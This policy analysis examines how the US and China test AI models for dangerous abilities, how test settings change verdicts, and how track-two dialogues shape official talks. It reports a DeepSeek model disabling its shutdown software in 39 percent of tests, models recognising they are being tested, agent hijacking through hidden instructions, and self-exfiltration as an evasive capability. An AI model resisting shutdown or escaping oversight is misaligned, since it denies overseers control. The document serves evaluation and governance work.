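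Behaviour tests are the most relevant to loss of control, but their results can depend on a single sentence in the model's instructions. Fangcun AI, a Beijing group whose core members come from Tsinghua University, ran 34 behaviour tests on a DeepSeek model in October 2026. When Fangcun warned the model that it was about to be shut down, it disabled the shutdown software in 39 percent of tests. When Fangcun also told it explicitly to allow the shutdown, the figure fell to 2 percent, according to The Straits Times' *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests*.

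The first figure shows what the model does when its user has not thought about shutdown, and the second shows whether a clear order works. With a threshold of 10 percent, the model would pass on one figure and fail on the other, so the two governments would also need to agree on the instructions. Fangcun added that the model often seemed to recognise that it was being tested, so it could behave worse in normal use than either figure suggests.

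### Who tests in the United States

CAISI recently became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. It released five reports on Chinese open-weight models between January 2025 and the summer of 2026, according to *Test, Standardize, Restrict*, a Just Security article by a former head of AI diplomacy at the State Department.

To compare models, CAISI gives them tasks in areas such as mathematics, software and hacking. It estimates each model's overall ability from which tasks it solves and how hard they are. A model that scores 400 points higher than another has ten times better odds of solving a given task, for example a 50 percent chance instead of about 9 percent. CAISI estimated in the spring of 2026 that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind the leading models. It found that GLM-5.2, released in June, was about as capable overall as an OpenAI model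 from the previous December.

The centre may not be able to keep this up. It has a budget of $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's, and no permanent leader. It has stopped publishing its research, according to the Associated Press's *Staff at the US center for AI safety*. Two former officials told the AP that the White House had recently asked the centre's staff to report to it informally. Some think this could bring the centre more money and influence, while critics fear that officials will tone down its findings to please the industry.

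The White House finalised a voluntary testing framework for advanced models on 3 August 2026 but did not disclose the document or the measurements it uses (Wang, 2026, *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*). It had still not published the framework in September (CBS News, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*). Chinese officials can therefore read how CAISI tested GLM-5.2, but not how the US government plans to evaluate the next American model.

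### Who tests in China

No single Chinese body does what CAISI does. The China AI Safety and Development Association, launched in February 2025, describes itself as China's counterpart to foreign AI safety institutes. But *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) found that it mainly represents China abroad and did not appear to be set up to test models. American testers who wanted to compare their work with that of Chinese testers would have to approach other organizations.

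*Chinese AISI Counterparts*, a 2024 survey, recommended the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a think tank under the industry ministry, for discussions of evaluation. CAICT's tests cover gender bias, violent content and "public order and morality", and one checks whether models appeal for rights of their own. Companies sign up voluntarily. CAICT scheduled its 2026 safety tests for June and July and planned to issue certificates and publicise results afterwards, according to ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*.

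Since its first framework, TC260 has set up a working group on AI safety and published a 90-page report on the risks of AI agents, according to Concordia AI's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats*. Zhou Bowen, the director of Shanghai AI Lab, chairs the working group. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26* reports that he proposed exploring ways for countries to recognise each other's evaluation results at the group's first meeting, on 31 March 2026. Mutual recognition would go further than Bessent's exchange of practices.

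Shanghai AI Lab also helped write the most developed Chinese thresholds. In July 2025 it and Concordia AI published a framework that sets two limits for each of several extreme risks. If a model crosses the *yellow line*, its developer should add safeguards and restrict the model's use. If it crosses the *red line*, development or deployment should stop. In the lab's first round of tests, no model crossed a red line.

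Concordia AI has since run its own monitoring platform, which began with models from 15 developers around the world, including OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepSeek. It tracks hacking, biological and chemical risks, and loss of control, according to *10 key insights from the frontier AI risk monitoring*. In August 2026 Concordia reported in its newsletter, *AI Safety in China*, that its risk scores had risen severalfold and several models had crossed a key threshold. Concordia is not a government body, so crossing one of its thresholds does not oblige a company to act.

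### What companies publish

Concordia's *State of AI Safety in China*, published on 14 July 2026, found that only five of ten leading Chinese developers reported safety results alongside any release over the past year. *The Art of (Not) Making an AI Safety Deal With China* (Thorbecke, 2026) cites this figure as evidence that Chinese companies need to improve basic safety practices.

The research firm SemiAnalysis used a stricter measure and got a much lower number. It reviewed 857 models that nine Chinese companies had released since 2021 and found published safety results for 31 of them, or 3.6 percent. Only nine of the models had results by launch, according to The Indian Express' *China AI developers publish safety tests for just 3.6% of model releases*. The two findings are compatible because Concordia counted companies and SemiAnalysis counted models. A company that released 50 models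 and reported results for one would pass Concordia's test and score 2 percent on SemiAnalysis's. Neither number measures how much testing the companies did in private.

SemiAnalysis gave no equivalent figure for American companies, so the 3.6 percent does not show how far behind Chinese companies are. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have published safety reports for some of their major models, but nobody would expect one for every minor release. A more useful finding is that no major Chinese developer had released a leading text model with public test results in all three areas of hacking, biology and loss of control.

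The broadest recent comparison is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026*, in which Anthropic received the highest grade. Three companies failed: xAI from the United States, DeepSeek from China and Mistral from France. The best American companies publish more than Chinese ones, but xAI's failing grade shows that this is not true of the whole American industry. A former State Department official therefore overstates the difference in Just Security by writing that American developers test rigorously and publish extensively while Chinese developers do neither.

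A company can also publish a result without acting on it. By late 2025 at least 12 companies had written frameworks describing how they would test for severe risks and respond to them, according to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025). *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by the American evaluation group METR, found that the policies it compared set conditions for halting development or deployment. Some Chinese companies have signed the safety commitments from a 2024 summit in Seoul, which call for such frameworks, but none had fulfilled the commitments when AI Frontiers published *Is China Serious About AI Safety?*

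In August 2026, the Chinese company Z.ai acted on a test result. It said its new model, GLM-5.3, was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws that it would wait two weeks before releasing the model for download, while it tested and strengthened the safeguards, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Colville's *If Chinese AI Goes Rogue, Expect Opacity* reports that Z.ai also published a list of flaws the model had found, later took it down, and said future findings would go through state databases. Even a company that wants to disclose more may need Beijing's permission.

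### How one model can pass and fail the same threshold

Suppose the two governments agree that a model is dangerous if it succeeds at a simulated attack at least 50 percent of the time. A model succeeds on 10 percent of its attempts, each independent of the others. American testers allow one attempt and record a 10 percent success rate. Chinese testers allow ten attempts and count the model as successful if any one works.

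The chance that all ten attempts fail is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35 percent, so the chance of at least one success is about 65 percent. The Americans declare the model safe and the Chinese declare it dangerous, although both tested it on the same task and neither made a mistake.

| Attempts allowed | Chance of at least one success | Verdict at a 50 percent threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 percent | Below |
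| 3 | 27 percent | Below |
| 5 | 41 percent | Below |
| 7 | 52 percent | Above |
| 10 | 65 percent | Above |
| 22 | 90 percent | Above |

The right number of attempts depends on the scenario. A criminal looking for flaws in a program he has downloaded can try as often as he likes, so ten attempts may be too few. Someone breaking into a bank may get only one attempt, because a failure could alert the bank's staff.

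The calculation also assumes that the model has the same chance of success on every attempt. Suppose instead that it always solves one task in ten and never solves the other nine. Its average is still 10 percent, but extra attempts would not help, so both testers would record that figure. To tell this model from one with an even chance on every task, testers have to publish results for each task as well as the average.

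Another problem is that Kimi K3 made only ten attempts at The Last Ones, too few to estimate its success rate precisely. It succeeded once, which by a standard statistical calculation is compatible with a true rate anywhere between less than 1 percent and about 45 percent. More attempts would narrow the range, but they can be expensive. Each of Kimi K3's attempts could use up to 100 million *tokens*, the units of text that a model reads and writes.

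A usable threshold would therefore have to include the test method. The two countries would have far less to argue about if the threshold were "completes the attack at least once in ten attempts, using no more than 100 million tokens each time" rather than "succeeds half the time".

### Language, tools and access

The language of a test can affect the result as much as the number of attempts. When CAISI tested Kimi K2 Thinking, an earlier Moonshot model, it found heavy political censorship in Chinese but relatively little in English, Spanish or Arabic. Safeguards against helping with weapons or hacking could vary by language too, so a model that passed in English would also need testing in Chinese.

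The subject of a request can also affect the result. The security company CrowdStrike found that DeepSeek-R1 was up to 50 percent more likely to write code with severe security flaws when the prompt mentioned topics that the Communist Party considers sensitive, according to Just Security. An ordinary coding test would miss this because its prompts wouldn't normally mention Tibet or Taiwan. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) warned in November that Chinese models could behave differently from American ones in ways that ordinary evaluations may not detect.

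CAISI's work on GLM-5.2 shows that smaller choices in testing also affect scores. The model's mathematics scores were 5 to 10 percent lower without a prompt that Z.ai had recommended. On a well-known software test, CAISI tends to record lower scores than other testers do, probably because it gives models different instructions, tools and token limits. CAISI's own scores for GLM-5.2 on ExploitBench, a public hacking test, also differed, from 21.4 percent in early July to 24 percent in a joint assessment with UK AISI two weeks later. The difference is small, but only the second score would exceed a threshold of 23 percent.

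Testers also need comparable access to the models. CAISI downloaded GLM-5.2 and ran it on its own servers, and warned that Z.ai's online service might give different results, especially on safeguards. The joint British and American team could run only some of its tests on Kimi K3 because of how the model was hosted. For leading American models, CAISI could use versions that the public cannot get, with the outer safeguards turned off.

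Chinese testers are unlikely to get versions of American models without safety filters. If they used the public version of a model and it failed to attack a simulated network, they would not know whether it lacked the skill or a filter had blocked it.

### Five levels of agreement

The two governments could solve these problems in stages by agreeing on tests at five levels, each more demanding than the one before. The table gives an invented example of each level for cyberattacks.

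| Level | What the two governments might agree |
|---|---|
| Vocabulary of tests | A "capability test" means a test with the outer safeguards turned off |
| Reporting format | Every result states the model version, language, tools, safeguards, token limit and number of attempts |
| Method | Both use a simulated network of similar difficulty and allow ten attempts |
| Threshold | A model that completes the attack in five of ten attempts needs stronger safeguards before release |
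| Joint or reciprocal testing | Testers from both countries examine one American and one Chinese model |

Specialists would need only a few meetings to agree on a shared vocabulary. American and Chinese testers already divide their work in similar but not identical ways. For example, CAISI has a separate category for tests of whether outsiders can hijack an agent by hiding instructions in its emails or documents, while another tester might count these as safeguard tests. The earlier glossaries suggest that the two sides could at least write down such differences.

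A reporting format would help more, because it would let each side see why the other's result differed from its own. It would require testers to disclose their settings but not their questions. The British and American assessment of Kimi K3 is a good example. It fits on one web page yet gives the number of attempts, the token limit and the test's main weaknesses. The shortage of published results is a bigger obstacle than designing the form, although the two governments could fill in the form privately.

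To agree on a method, the United States and China would need to run the same test or two tests that are demonstrably similar. Testers in both countries already use tools made by others. CAISI ran Carnegie Mellon University's ExploitBench with testing software from the British institute, and Shanghai AI Lab's evaluation platform includes outside tests such as TruthfulQA, which measures whether a model gives truthful answers. The United States and nine other governments also share evaluation methods through the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, according to Just Security. China is not a member, so the network shows how friendly governments cooperate but is only indirect evidence of how rivals might.

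Thresholds are much harder to agree on because they have consequences. Washington has not published the measurements in its framework, and SemiAnalysis notes that TC260's framework does not impose mandatory duties when a model reaches a certain capability level. The two governments would therefore be trying to match thresholds that neither has made public. Company policies and the Shanghai red lines show that specialists can write thresholds, and Z.ai's delay shows that a worrying result can hold up a release, though that delay was voluntary and lasted only two weeks. A binding rule would face the same competitive pressures as limits on development.

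Joint testing is technically possible and can be quick. UK AISI and CAISI published their assessment of Kimi K3 on 23 July, a week after Moonshot released the model. But Britain and the United States are close allies, and they were testing a third country's product, so neither had to expose its own companies to the other.

American and Chinese testers could begin with models that both can download, such as GLM-5.2 and OpenAI's gpt-oss. Both sides would run the same public test on these models and compare scores. This would reveal nothing new about either country's best systems, and any gap in the scores would come from differences in how they ran the test or from chance.

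Testing the strongest closed models would require companies to trust a foreign government's staff. Zhou's proposal for mutual recognition would avoid this by having each country test its own models and accept the other's results. But each government would then have to trust the other's testers, which is unlikely while CAISI does not share its research and Chinese developers publish so little.

### What the two sides can safely share

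Testers may give away knowledge that helps someone build a more dangerous model, or reveal how advanced their country's models are. *Topics for track IIs* (Guest and Williams, 2024) analyses both dangers for unofficial talks, and the same reasoning applies to official ones.

Guest and Williams distinguish between offensive capabilities, such as knowledge of biological weapons, and evasive capabilities, which would help a model escape human oversight. A model with evasive capabilities might, for example, copy itself to a server that its developer does not control. Testers often have to draw out a model's full ability, so explaining how to test for an offensive capability can also explain how to bring it out. Guest and Williams think tests for evasion are safer to share, because a rival would find it harder to use a model that escapes its own operators as a weapon against someone else.

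The distinction is useful but not absolute. Guest and Williams acknowledge that methods for testing whether a model can act alone could help developers build better agents of any kind. Hackers might also want software that resists being shut down. Some offensive tests, such as ExploitBench, are already public, so Chinese testers would learn little new from discussing them. They could learn a great deal from an unpublished biological test.

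Even knowing that a test exists can give the other side information about a country's models. If American officials suddenly asked to discuss tests for a particular biological danger, Chinese officials might infer that an unreleased American model had shown signs of it. Some testing advice only makes sense for models above a certain level of capability, so offering it suggests that a country has such a model. The two sides could limit this problem by agreeing in advance to discuss every listed risk at each meeting, whether or not anything had changed.

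Several kinds of information carry little risk:

- who tests a model, and at what stage before release;
- how much access testers get, and who pays them;
- the settings behind results that are already public;
- general lessons about tests for evasion, such as how to spot a model that knows it is being tested.

Officials should be more careful with results for unreleased models and with the methods testers use to draw out dangerous abilities. They have good reason to withhold the questions and answers in biological and chemical tests altogether. CAISI already names its biology test and reports how often GLM-5.2 answered without publishing the questions.

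### Fears about how the other side would use the tests

Chinese officials have reason to suspect that American evaluations also serve commercial and strategic ends. When CAISI published its first full comparison of DeepSeek's models with American ones in 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick called it an evaluation of "American vs. adversary AI" and said it proved that "American AI dominates", according to NIST, CAISI's parent agency. The former State Department official wants to go further and use test results as evidence for restricting Chinese models in the United States under existing Commerce Department powers. He also wants Washington to weaken China's AI developers by tightening export controls.

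Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account linked to China's state broadcaster, warned before the September talks that AI safety could become another way to contain China's technological rise, according to Thorbecke. In July, Xi criticised governments for "overstretching the national security concept".

CAISI's technical work looks fairer than the politics around it. Its testers wrote that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model in the world when it came out, and that none of the publicly available attacks they tried had hijacked it. They also reproduced some of Z.ai's own scores to check that they had set the model up properly. Testers who only wanted to embarrass a competitor would not have made these choices. But Chinese officials can check whether the work is fair only because CAISI published its methods. CAISI's recent silence and closer ties to the White House will make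 it harder to ease their suspicions.

American officials have the opposite worry, that good tests would help Chinese companies build better models. If a test awards points for each stage of a cyberattack, developers can use it to train a model by rewarding each stage the model completes. The House committee has complained that American firms are supplying data that trains Chinese models, and its members would presumably object if the government supplied tests too.

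Sharing a test can also ruin it. Once its questions are public, they may end up in a model's training data, and a high score may then reflect memory more than skill. Z.ai ranked GLM-5.2 between two of Anthropic's recent models, Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, on coding. But on a private software test that CAISI wrote, GLM-5.2 scored well below the older Opus 4.6.

Both problems have a partial solution. The two governments could agree on what a test must measure, how hard it should be and how testers should report the results. Each could then write its own questions and keep them secret, so that neither would give the other questions to train a model on. To check that the two versions were equally hard, each government could run its own on the same few open-weight models, and the two could compare scores.

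## Why experts in unofficial talks and former officials judge the prospects differently

American and Chinese experts who meet unofficially have already agreed in writing on some of the risks a shared list would need. They have named AI-assisted cyberattacks and biological attacks as threats to both countries, and they want their governments to compare ways of testing AI for dangerous abilities. Former American officials who have negotiated with China are much less confident that governments can make progress on these subjects.

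### What the experts have agreed in writing

Concordia AI counts 12 unofficial, or "track-two", dialogues on AI between China and the West, according to Jay Kimmel, a former US diplomat who is now a fellow at the research organisation GovAI. Three long-running series show what Chinese and American experts can agree on.

The International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) are mainly for scientists. Yoshua Bengio, Andrew Yao, the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell and Zhang Ya-Qin, a former president of the Chinese technology company Baidu, convened the first meeting in October 2023. They wanted to build a shared understanding of the risks and to inform talks between governments, according to *Leading Scientists Call for Global Action at International Dialogue on AI Safety* (2023). The participants come from many countries, and Russell is the only one of the four who works in the United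 States.

Each of the five meetings has ended with a joint statement. IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world* summarises the first four, and Wasil and Durgin's *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance* (2024) quotes the first in more detail. The full London statement is in Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026).

| Meeting | What the signatories wanted |
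|---|---|
| Oxford, October 2023 | Leading developers to spend a third of their AI research budgets on safety; immediate shutdown of any system that crosses a red line |
| Beijing, March 2024 | No development of systems that can copy or improve themselves, seek power, deceive their makers, or help people build weapons of mass destruction or carry out cyberattacks |
| Venice, September 2024 | Emergency agreements between countries; proof from developers that their systems are safe; research on how to check such claims |
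| Shanghai, July 2025 | Testing and monitoring of models that might deceive people; global red lines that others can verify |
| London, April 2026 | Joint efforts by governments, especially the American and Chinese ones, to prevent AI-enabled cyberattacks and biological misuse |

The scientists have moved closer to the governments' concerns. In 2024 they wanted a ban on systems that improve themselves, which neither government has publicly proposed. In London they concentrated on hackers and terrorists, the dangers both governments find easiest to name, but they still asked for more than either government has offered. They wanted governments and developers to set thresholds of hacking ability that would trigger testing and delay a model's release, and they wanted a "legal compact" to back the thresholds. They also called for mandatory screening of orders for synthetic DNA and similar material,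 which a terrorist would need to build a virus from a computer file.

The series run by the Brookings Institution and Tsinghua's CISS is smaller and more focused on military matters. It had held 14 rounds by June 2026, according to Xiao and colleagues. Chris Meserole, who helped start it while at Brookings, said at a Brookings event in January 2025 that he and his colleagues had worried about an arms race between two countries that barely talked to each other about AI. They chose a two-country format because useful rules on nuclear weapons had usually begun between two rivals and spread from there.

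Former officials such as Colin Kahl play a large part in this series. The two teams have published reports and separate glossaries of AI terms, but no joint list of risks. At the same event, Xiao said the dialogue had met its original aims of opening a channel and building understanding among the experts, but that tension between the two countries had limited its progress.

The third series deals with the digital economy. Former officials, academics and business people held its eighth round in Beijing in October 2025, and their conclusions are in the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations' *U.S.-China Track II Dialogue on the Digital Economy* (2025). Unlike the Brookings and Tsinghua glossaries, this is a single text that both delegations accepted. Its passages on AI come close to an agenda for official talks:

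- The two governments should start talks on AI safety and security that concentrate on "interoperable evaluation and testing methods". The participants thought this was more realistic in the near term than uniform standards.
- Leading AI companies and safety experts should hold a high-level dialogue on loss of control, protected from pressures in the wider relationship.
- Neither country should launch cyberattacks on the other's AI data centres or critical infrastructure.
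- Both countries should promote red lines for AI, at the United Nations and elsewhere, and invite countries such as Britain, Canada and Singapore to discuss extreme risks.

"Interoperable" presumably means that testers in one country could understand and use the other's results even if the two countries used different tests. The proposal would then fall between a common reporting format and a common method. The participants also noted that *anquan* is ambiguous.

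### Kimmel's survey

Kimmel published a survey in the newsletter ChinaTalk in September 2026, shortly before Xi's visit to Washington. He asked two groups to rate 12 possible topics for an official dialogue on AI safety. Seven respondents were former US officials who had taken part in government talks with China under Obama, Trump or Biden. The other six took part in track-two work on AI safety.

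They gave each topic two scores from 1 to 5. *Feasibility* was the chance that a government dialogue could lead to meaningful progress, given the many ways US-China talks can fail. *Value* was the topic's importance for reducing serious risks from advanced AI.

Both groups broadly agreed that cooperation would be valuable, although the track-two group considered the topics more urgent. They differed more on feasibility. The former officials put only two topics above 50 percent:

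- reducing nuclear risk, on which the two countries had already reached an understanding in 2024;
- using new AI models to find and repair security flaws in open-source software, the freely shared code that companies and governments everywhere rely on.

The track-two group was more optimistic on nearly every topic. Four topics led when Kimmel combined feasibility and value:

- the risk that current or near-future models could help someone make or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, or explosives;
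- biosecurity controls on AI models;
- risks from non-state actors;
- renewed discussions on nuclear risk.

The first three overlap a good deal, since a terrorist who used a model to design a virus would fall under all three. Kimmel thinks they did well because specialists can discuss them in technical terms and the two governments' interests generally align. He suggests that a working group start with these risks, first exchanging information in ways that require little of either side and later cooperating more closely.

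But his combined ranking hides some of the disagreement. Of the four leading topics, the former officials rated only nuclear risk above 50 percent for feasibility. The other three must have ranked that high because of high scores for value, the track-two group's optimism, or both. Software repair did not make the top four even though the former officials thought it feasible, probably because respondents considered it less important than preventing a biological attack.

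With only 13 respondents, one person could change a result. Suppose that the middle score of 3 corresponds to 50 percent, and that six of the seven former officials give a topic a 3. If the seventh gives it a 4, the average is 3.14, just above the 50 percent mark, but a 2 would make the average 2.86, just below it. The track-two group's optimism on nearly every topic is more convincing than any single score. But the same six people rated all 12 topics, so one or two very hopeful respondents could have raised all 12 averages.

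Kimmel found the former officials through his own professional contacts, and the track-two group through contacts and referrals. All the former officials were American, so the survey doesn't show how current or former Chinese officials see the prospects. The definition of feasibility included a reminder of how often talks fail, which may have made respondents more pessimistic if they saw it.

The choice of topics put to the former officials was not entirely neutral either, because people involved in track-two talks had influenced it. Kimmel took some of the topics from the comparison of 44 documents by Siddiqui and colleagues, and Saad Siddiqui works for the Safe AI Forum, which organises IDAIS.

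The survey is therefore weak evidence of the gap's size, but other evidence suggests that the gap is real. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) reports scepticism about official AI talks among former US officials and calls it appropriate after the poor results of the Geneva meeting. Ryan Hass, a former US official and member of the Brookings dialogue, says in Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026) that he has heard doubts about the value of track-two talks both in government and since leaving it.

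### Four explanations for the gap

The simplest explanation is selection. Experts who think talks with China are pointless seldom spend years attending them, so a survey of participants will mostly reach hopeful people. Selection also affects what those experts appear to agree on. Wasil and Durgin, for example, found that specialists in both countries worried about AI escaping human control, but they had looked for statements that acknowledged extreme risks and did not try to measure how many specialists thought such risks likely.

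The former officials were also a selected group, since Kimmel chose people who had taken part in official talks with China, many of which had gone badly. An official who had spent those years negotiating with Britain might have been more hopeful about diplomacy in general. Selection could therefore explain much of the gap between the two groups, and a survey of this kind cannot rule that out.

A second explanation is that track-two participants do not face the political consequences of what they propose. R. David Edelman, another former US official in the Brookings dialogue, says that governments have "total deniability" over what the experts discuss. This frees the experts to explore new ideas, but it also means they risk little by agreeing. In October 2025 the digital economy group recommended replacing broad restrictions on advanced chips with permits for chips whose uses raise no national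 security concerns. The Chinese delegation included the executive secretary of the country's semiconductor industry association, who had an obvious interest in the subject. An American official who signed the same text would have had to defend it to Congress.

The participants wrote that experts in both countries saw possible agreements that officials "under short-term political pressure" had been unable to work out. In the Chinese version of her September article, published by Tsinghua CISS, Xiao writes that the main obstacle is now political, because experts have already discussed many of the technical questions about misuse at IDAIS and in other track-two dialogues. She wants both sides to avoid new sanctions or technology restrictions just before the talks.

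But Kimmel's seven respondents are former officials, so, like the track-two experts, they don't have to defend an agreement to Congress. They were also predicting what governments would do rather than deciding what to sign. The political risk of an agreement explains the difference between the two groups' judgments only if the former officials remember that risk better than the track-two experts can imagine it.

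Technical knowledge is a third possible explanation. Someone who understands how testers examine a model may see useful exchanges that a diplomat would miss, such as comparing how many attempts each side allows in its tests. The way the two governments are organised makes such oversights more likely. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* argues that neither government has yet brought together the people who can evaluate models, the people with authority over national security, and the diplomats.

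Two things count against this explanation. The former officials favoured repairing open-source software, a fairly technical subject, so they were not simply avoiding what they did not understand. Technical knowledge also does not always make people hopeful. Matt Sheehan, who follows Chinese AI standards closely, said in ChinaTalk's *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?* that he had "pretty low expectations" of a grand bargain or of a hotline that either side would use promptly. He was more hopeful about working-level talks on how each country tests for risks. His knowledge seems to have made his proposals more modest and specific.

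The last explanation, *experience of failed talks*, fits the survey best. The former officials gave one of their two highest feasibility ratings to nuclear risk, on which the two governments had already reached some agreement. Kimmel attributes the divide partly to years of disappointing negotiations. He contrasts the former officials' caution with Plan A, a proposal by AI safety advocates under which the two countries would declare their computing power and pause AI training by 2029.

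But experienced people reach different conclusions. Hass calls the Geneva talks of 2024 "shambolic", yet he has stayed in the Brookings dialogue for seven years. He blames poor diplomatic preparation, which officials can correct by agreeing on an agenda before they meet. He also describes progress in track-two talks as jagged, with sudden advances after meetings that seem to achieve nothing. McGuire, another former Biden official, blames Beijing's motives instead. If he is right, better preparation would not help much.

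Former officials' expectations may therefore depend on why they think earlier talks failed. A better survey would ask them that directly, and would treat people who have both served in government and joined track-two talks, such as Hass, Edelman and Kahl, as a separate group. If their answers were close to those of other track-two participants, the gap between the two camps would more likely come from who joins such talks than from experience in government. Experience would be the more likely explanation if they agreed with the other former officials.

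### Disagreements within each country

Kimmel's two groups do not represent two national positions. American politicians do not divide along party lines over official AI talks, according to Semafor. Andy Kim, a Democratic senator who used to work at the State Department, was open to the idea but wanted details, while fellow Democrat Blumenthal was wary.

American specialists also disagree about whether Beijing shares one of the concerns that scored highest in the survey. In the ChinaTalk conversation, Sheehan suggested, in what he called a "half-baked take", that China worries less than the United States about attacks by foreign terrorists. He thought that Chinese officials usually associate terrorism with a particular ethnic group at home, and that when they feel under siege, it is mostly from the United States.

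Julian Gewirtz, who was senior director for China at the National Security Council under Biden, thought Sheehan was wrong. He argued that China's leaders plan obsessively for the worst case, and that any lack of concern about AI-assisted weapons came from doubts about what AI could do. If so, Beijing's concern should grow as models improve. If Sheehan is right, Chinese officials might accept "non-state actors" as a heading but put little effort into it. The Chinese official texts of 2025 and 2026, with their warnings about extremists and criminal networks, support Gewirtz's view somewhat more, but they do not settle the matter because a government can mention a threat without giving it much priority.

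Some Chinese specialists also have doubts. In May 2026 Xiao called a sweeping framework for cooperation "unrealistic", according to *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*. She preferred narrow subjects on which both countries clearly share a risk, and suggested both exchanges on safety testing and joint exercises that simulate an AI accident. Kimmel recommends something similar, but Xiao holds Washington more responsible for the political climate than Kimmel does. In the CISS report of June 2026, she wrote that treating China only as a rival leaves less room for cooperation.

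Her colleague Sun Chenghao is cautious about military subjects but wants broad cooperation elsewhere. He would build on existing principles before attempting detailed military talks or technical cooperation. He suggests extending human control from nuclear weapons to other weapons that countries rely on for deterrence, but thinks experts should first discuss in track-two meetings which weapons that would cover. Outside the military field, he wants the two countries to cooperate on unemployment, climate forecasting, public health and the ethics of AI. People who think talks last only if they stay narrow would worry that this agenda is too long.

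Cai Cuihong of Fudan University prefers a limited list of high-risk issues, but she insists that a few technological powers should not run AI governance by themselves. Analysts at the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, a foreign policy think tank in Beijing, argued in May that only China and the United States have the capacity to lead the rest of the world towards effective rules. Both favour talks with Washington, but Cai's approach would give other countries a larger say in any list the two governments drew up.

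None of these specialists speaks for the Chinese government. They are also less free than their American counterparts to contradict it in public, so their published views may understate the doubts that Chinese officials express in private.

### How an idea reaches the governments

Experts in unofficial (track-two) talks can't commit their governments to anything, so their work matters only if officials use it. Edelman says officials have no time for "100-hour dialogues" or 50-page studies of every question. Outside experts can do that work, find out which ideas the other side would consider, and brief officials at home. The officials can then adopt, change or ignore the ideas. Some experts also take ideas into government when they are appointed to official posts.

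The digital economy group describes a more formal sequence, in which track-two talks prepare for track 1.5 talks and then for official ones. Some track 1.5 talks already take place. Representatives of Chinese government agencies and think tanks met in Beijing on 25 August 2026 with an American group that included the Asia Society, and AI was on the agenda, according to MLex's *China-US Track 1.5 dialogue explores AI, trade cooperation* (2026).

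IDAIS participants presented their statements to senior Chinese officials after the meetings in Beijing and Shanghai, and IDAIS reports that the officials in Beijing "expressed enthusiasm". The Shanghai meeting ended on 25 July 2025, the day before China's premier spoke at the opening of the World AI Conference in the same city, according to Concordia AI's *Special Edition* (2025). IDAIS's accounts of its first four meetings do not mention similar presentations to serving American officials.

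Some Chinese participants also have jobs that let them act on what they sign. Two staff members of CAICT, the industry ministry's think tank, signed the Shanghai statement. Zhou Bowen, who took part in the Shanghai meeting, now chairs TC260's working group on AI safety. The chief executive of Zhipu AI (now Z.ai) signed the Beijing red lines in 2024. Their positions give the scientists' ideas a plausible route into Chinese standards and company practice, whatever happens in talks with Washington.

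Experts who meet officials do not necessarily influence them, however, and officials can show enthusiasm at a meeting without committing to anything. Human control of nuclear weapons is the best test of whether the unofficial talks influence policy, because it is the only idea from them that both presidents have clearly endorsed.

Before Biden and Xi met in Lima in November 2024, the Brookings and Tsinghua teams had agreed that people should control decisions to launch nuclear weapons. Brookings (2024) included the same idea in a plan for official AI talks published that January. Biden and Xi affirmed the principle in Lima. Kahl said afterwards that his team was "proud" of this, but he did not say that the dialogue had caused it. MacCarthy and Schonander do credit unofficial dialogues with influencing the earlier Geneva talks, writing that they "helped lay the groundwork" for them.

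Other explanations are at least as plausible. Breaking Defense's *Biden launches AI risk and safety talks with China* (2023) reported that by November 2023 experts already expected the two governments to agree on keeping the decision to use nuclear weapons in human hands, and that Beijing had shown signs of interest. Each government had its own reasons for doing so. Officials also did a good deal of work themselves. According to Kimmel, the two governments set up a working group on nuclear command and control in 2024.

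Gewirtz describes how AI safety in general reached the two presidents. He says Biden's officials pushed hard for it, but Beijing at first gave them "the cold shoulder". The national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, also raised it with China's foreign minister, Wang Yi. In Gewirtz's account, Beijing changed its position when it saw that other countries expected leadership and that talking carried little risk. He doesn't mention track-two talks. He may give the Biden administration too much of the credit because he worked for it, just as people who run track-two talks may overstate the talks' role.

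The evidence therefore shows that the experts had agreed on the idea before the presidents announced it, and that some of them knew the officials involved, but the presidents might have agreed without them. An official's memoir crediting the dialogue, or an experts' draft whose wording reappeared in the official statement, would be stronger evidence of the experts' influence, but neither has surfaced.

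The record on other ideas is thinner:

| Idea | In unofficial talks | Later official step | Evidence of influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human control of nuclear weapons | Agreed by the Brookings and Tsinghua teams before November 2024 | Biden and Xi affirm it in Lima | Moderate: the experts agreed first and had close links to officials, but both governments had their own reasons |
| Comparing ways of testing models | Recommended by the digital economy group in October 2025 | Bessent expects an exchange of testing practices, November 2026 | Weak: the idea was already common among specialists |
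| Keeping dangerous abilities from non-state actors | London statement, April 2026 | Bessent makes it his main example in May 2026 | Weak: the release of a powerful hacking model is a likelier cause |
| Red lines on loss of control | Beijing and Shanghai statements, 2024 and 2025 | Xi mentions the risk in July 2026; no joint red line | Weak: he may mean something different |

The second idea, exchanging test methods, may have come from the text of the digital economy dialogue. Bessent gave his November speech to the National Committee on US-China Relations, which had convened that dialogue. But he could also have got the idea elsewhere, since Sheehan and others had been proposing it for months.

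Gewirtz says that the Trump administration began to take AI safety seriously only after Anthropic briefed it on Mythos. Before that, senior officials had openly mocked the subject, and years of expert meetings had not changed their minds. The experts' work may still have helped officials decide what to discuss once they were interested.

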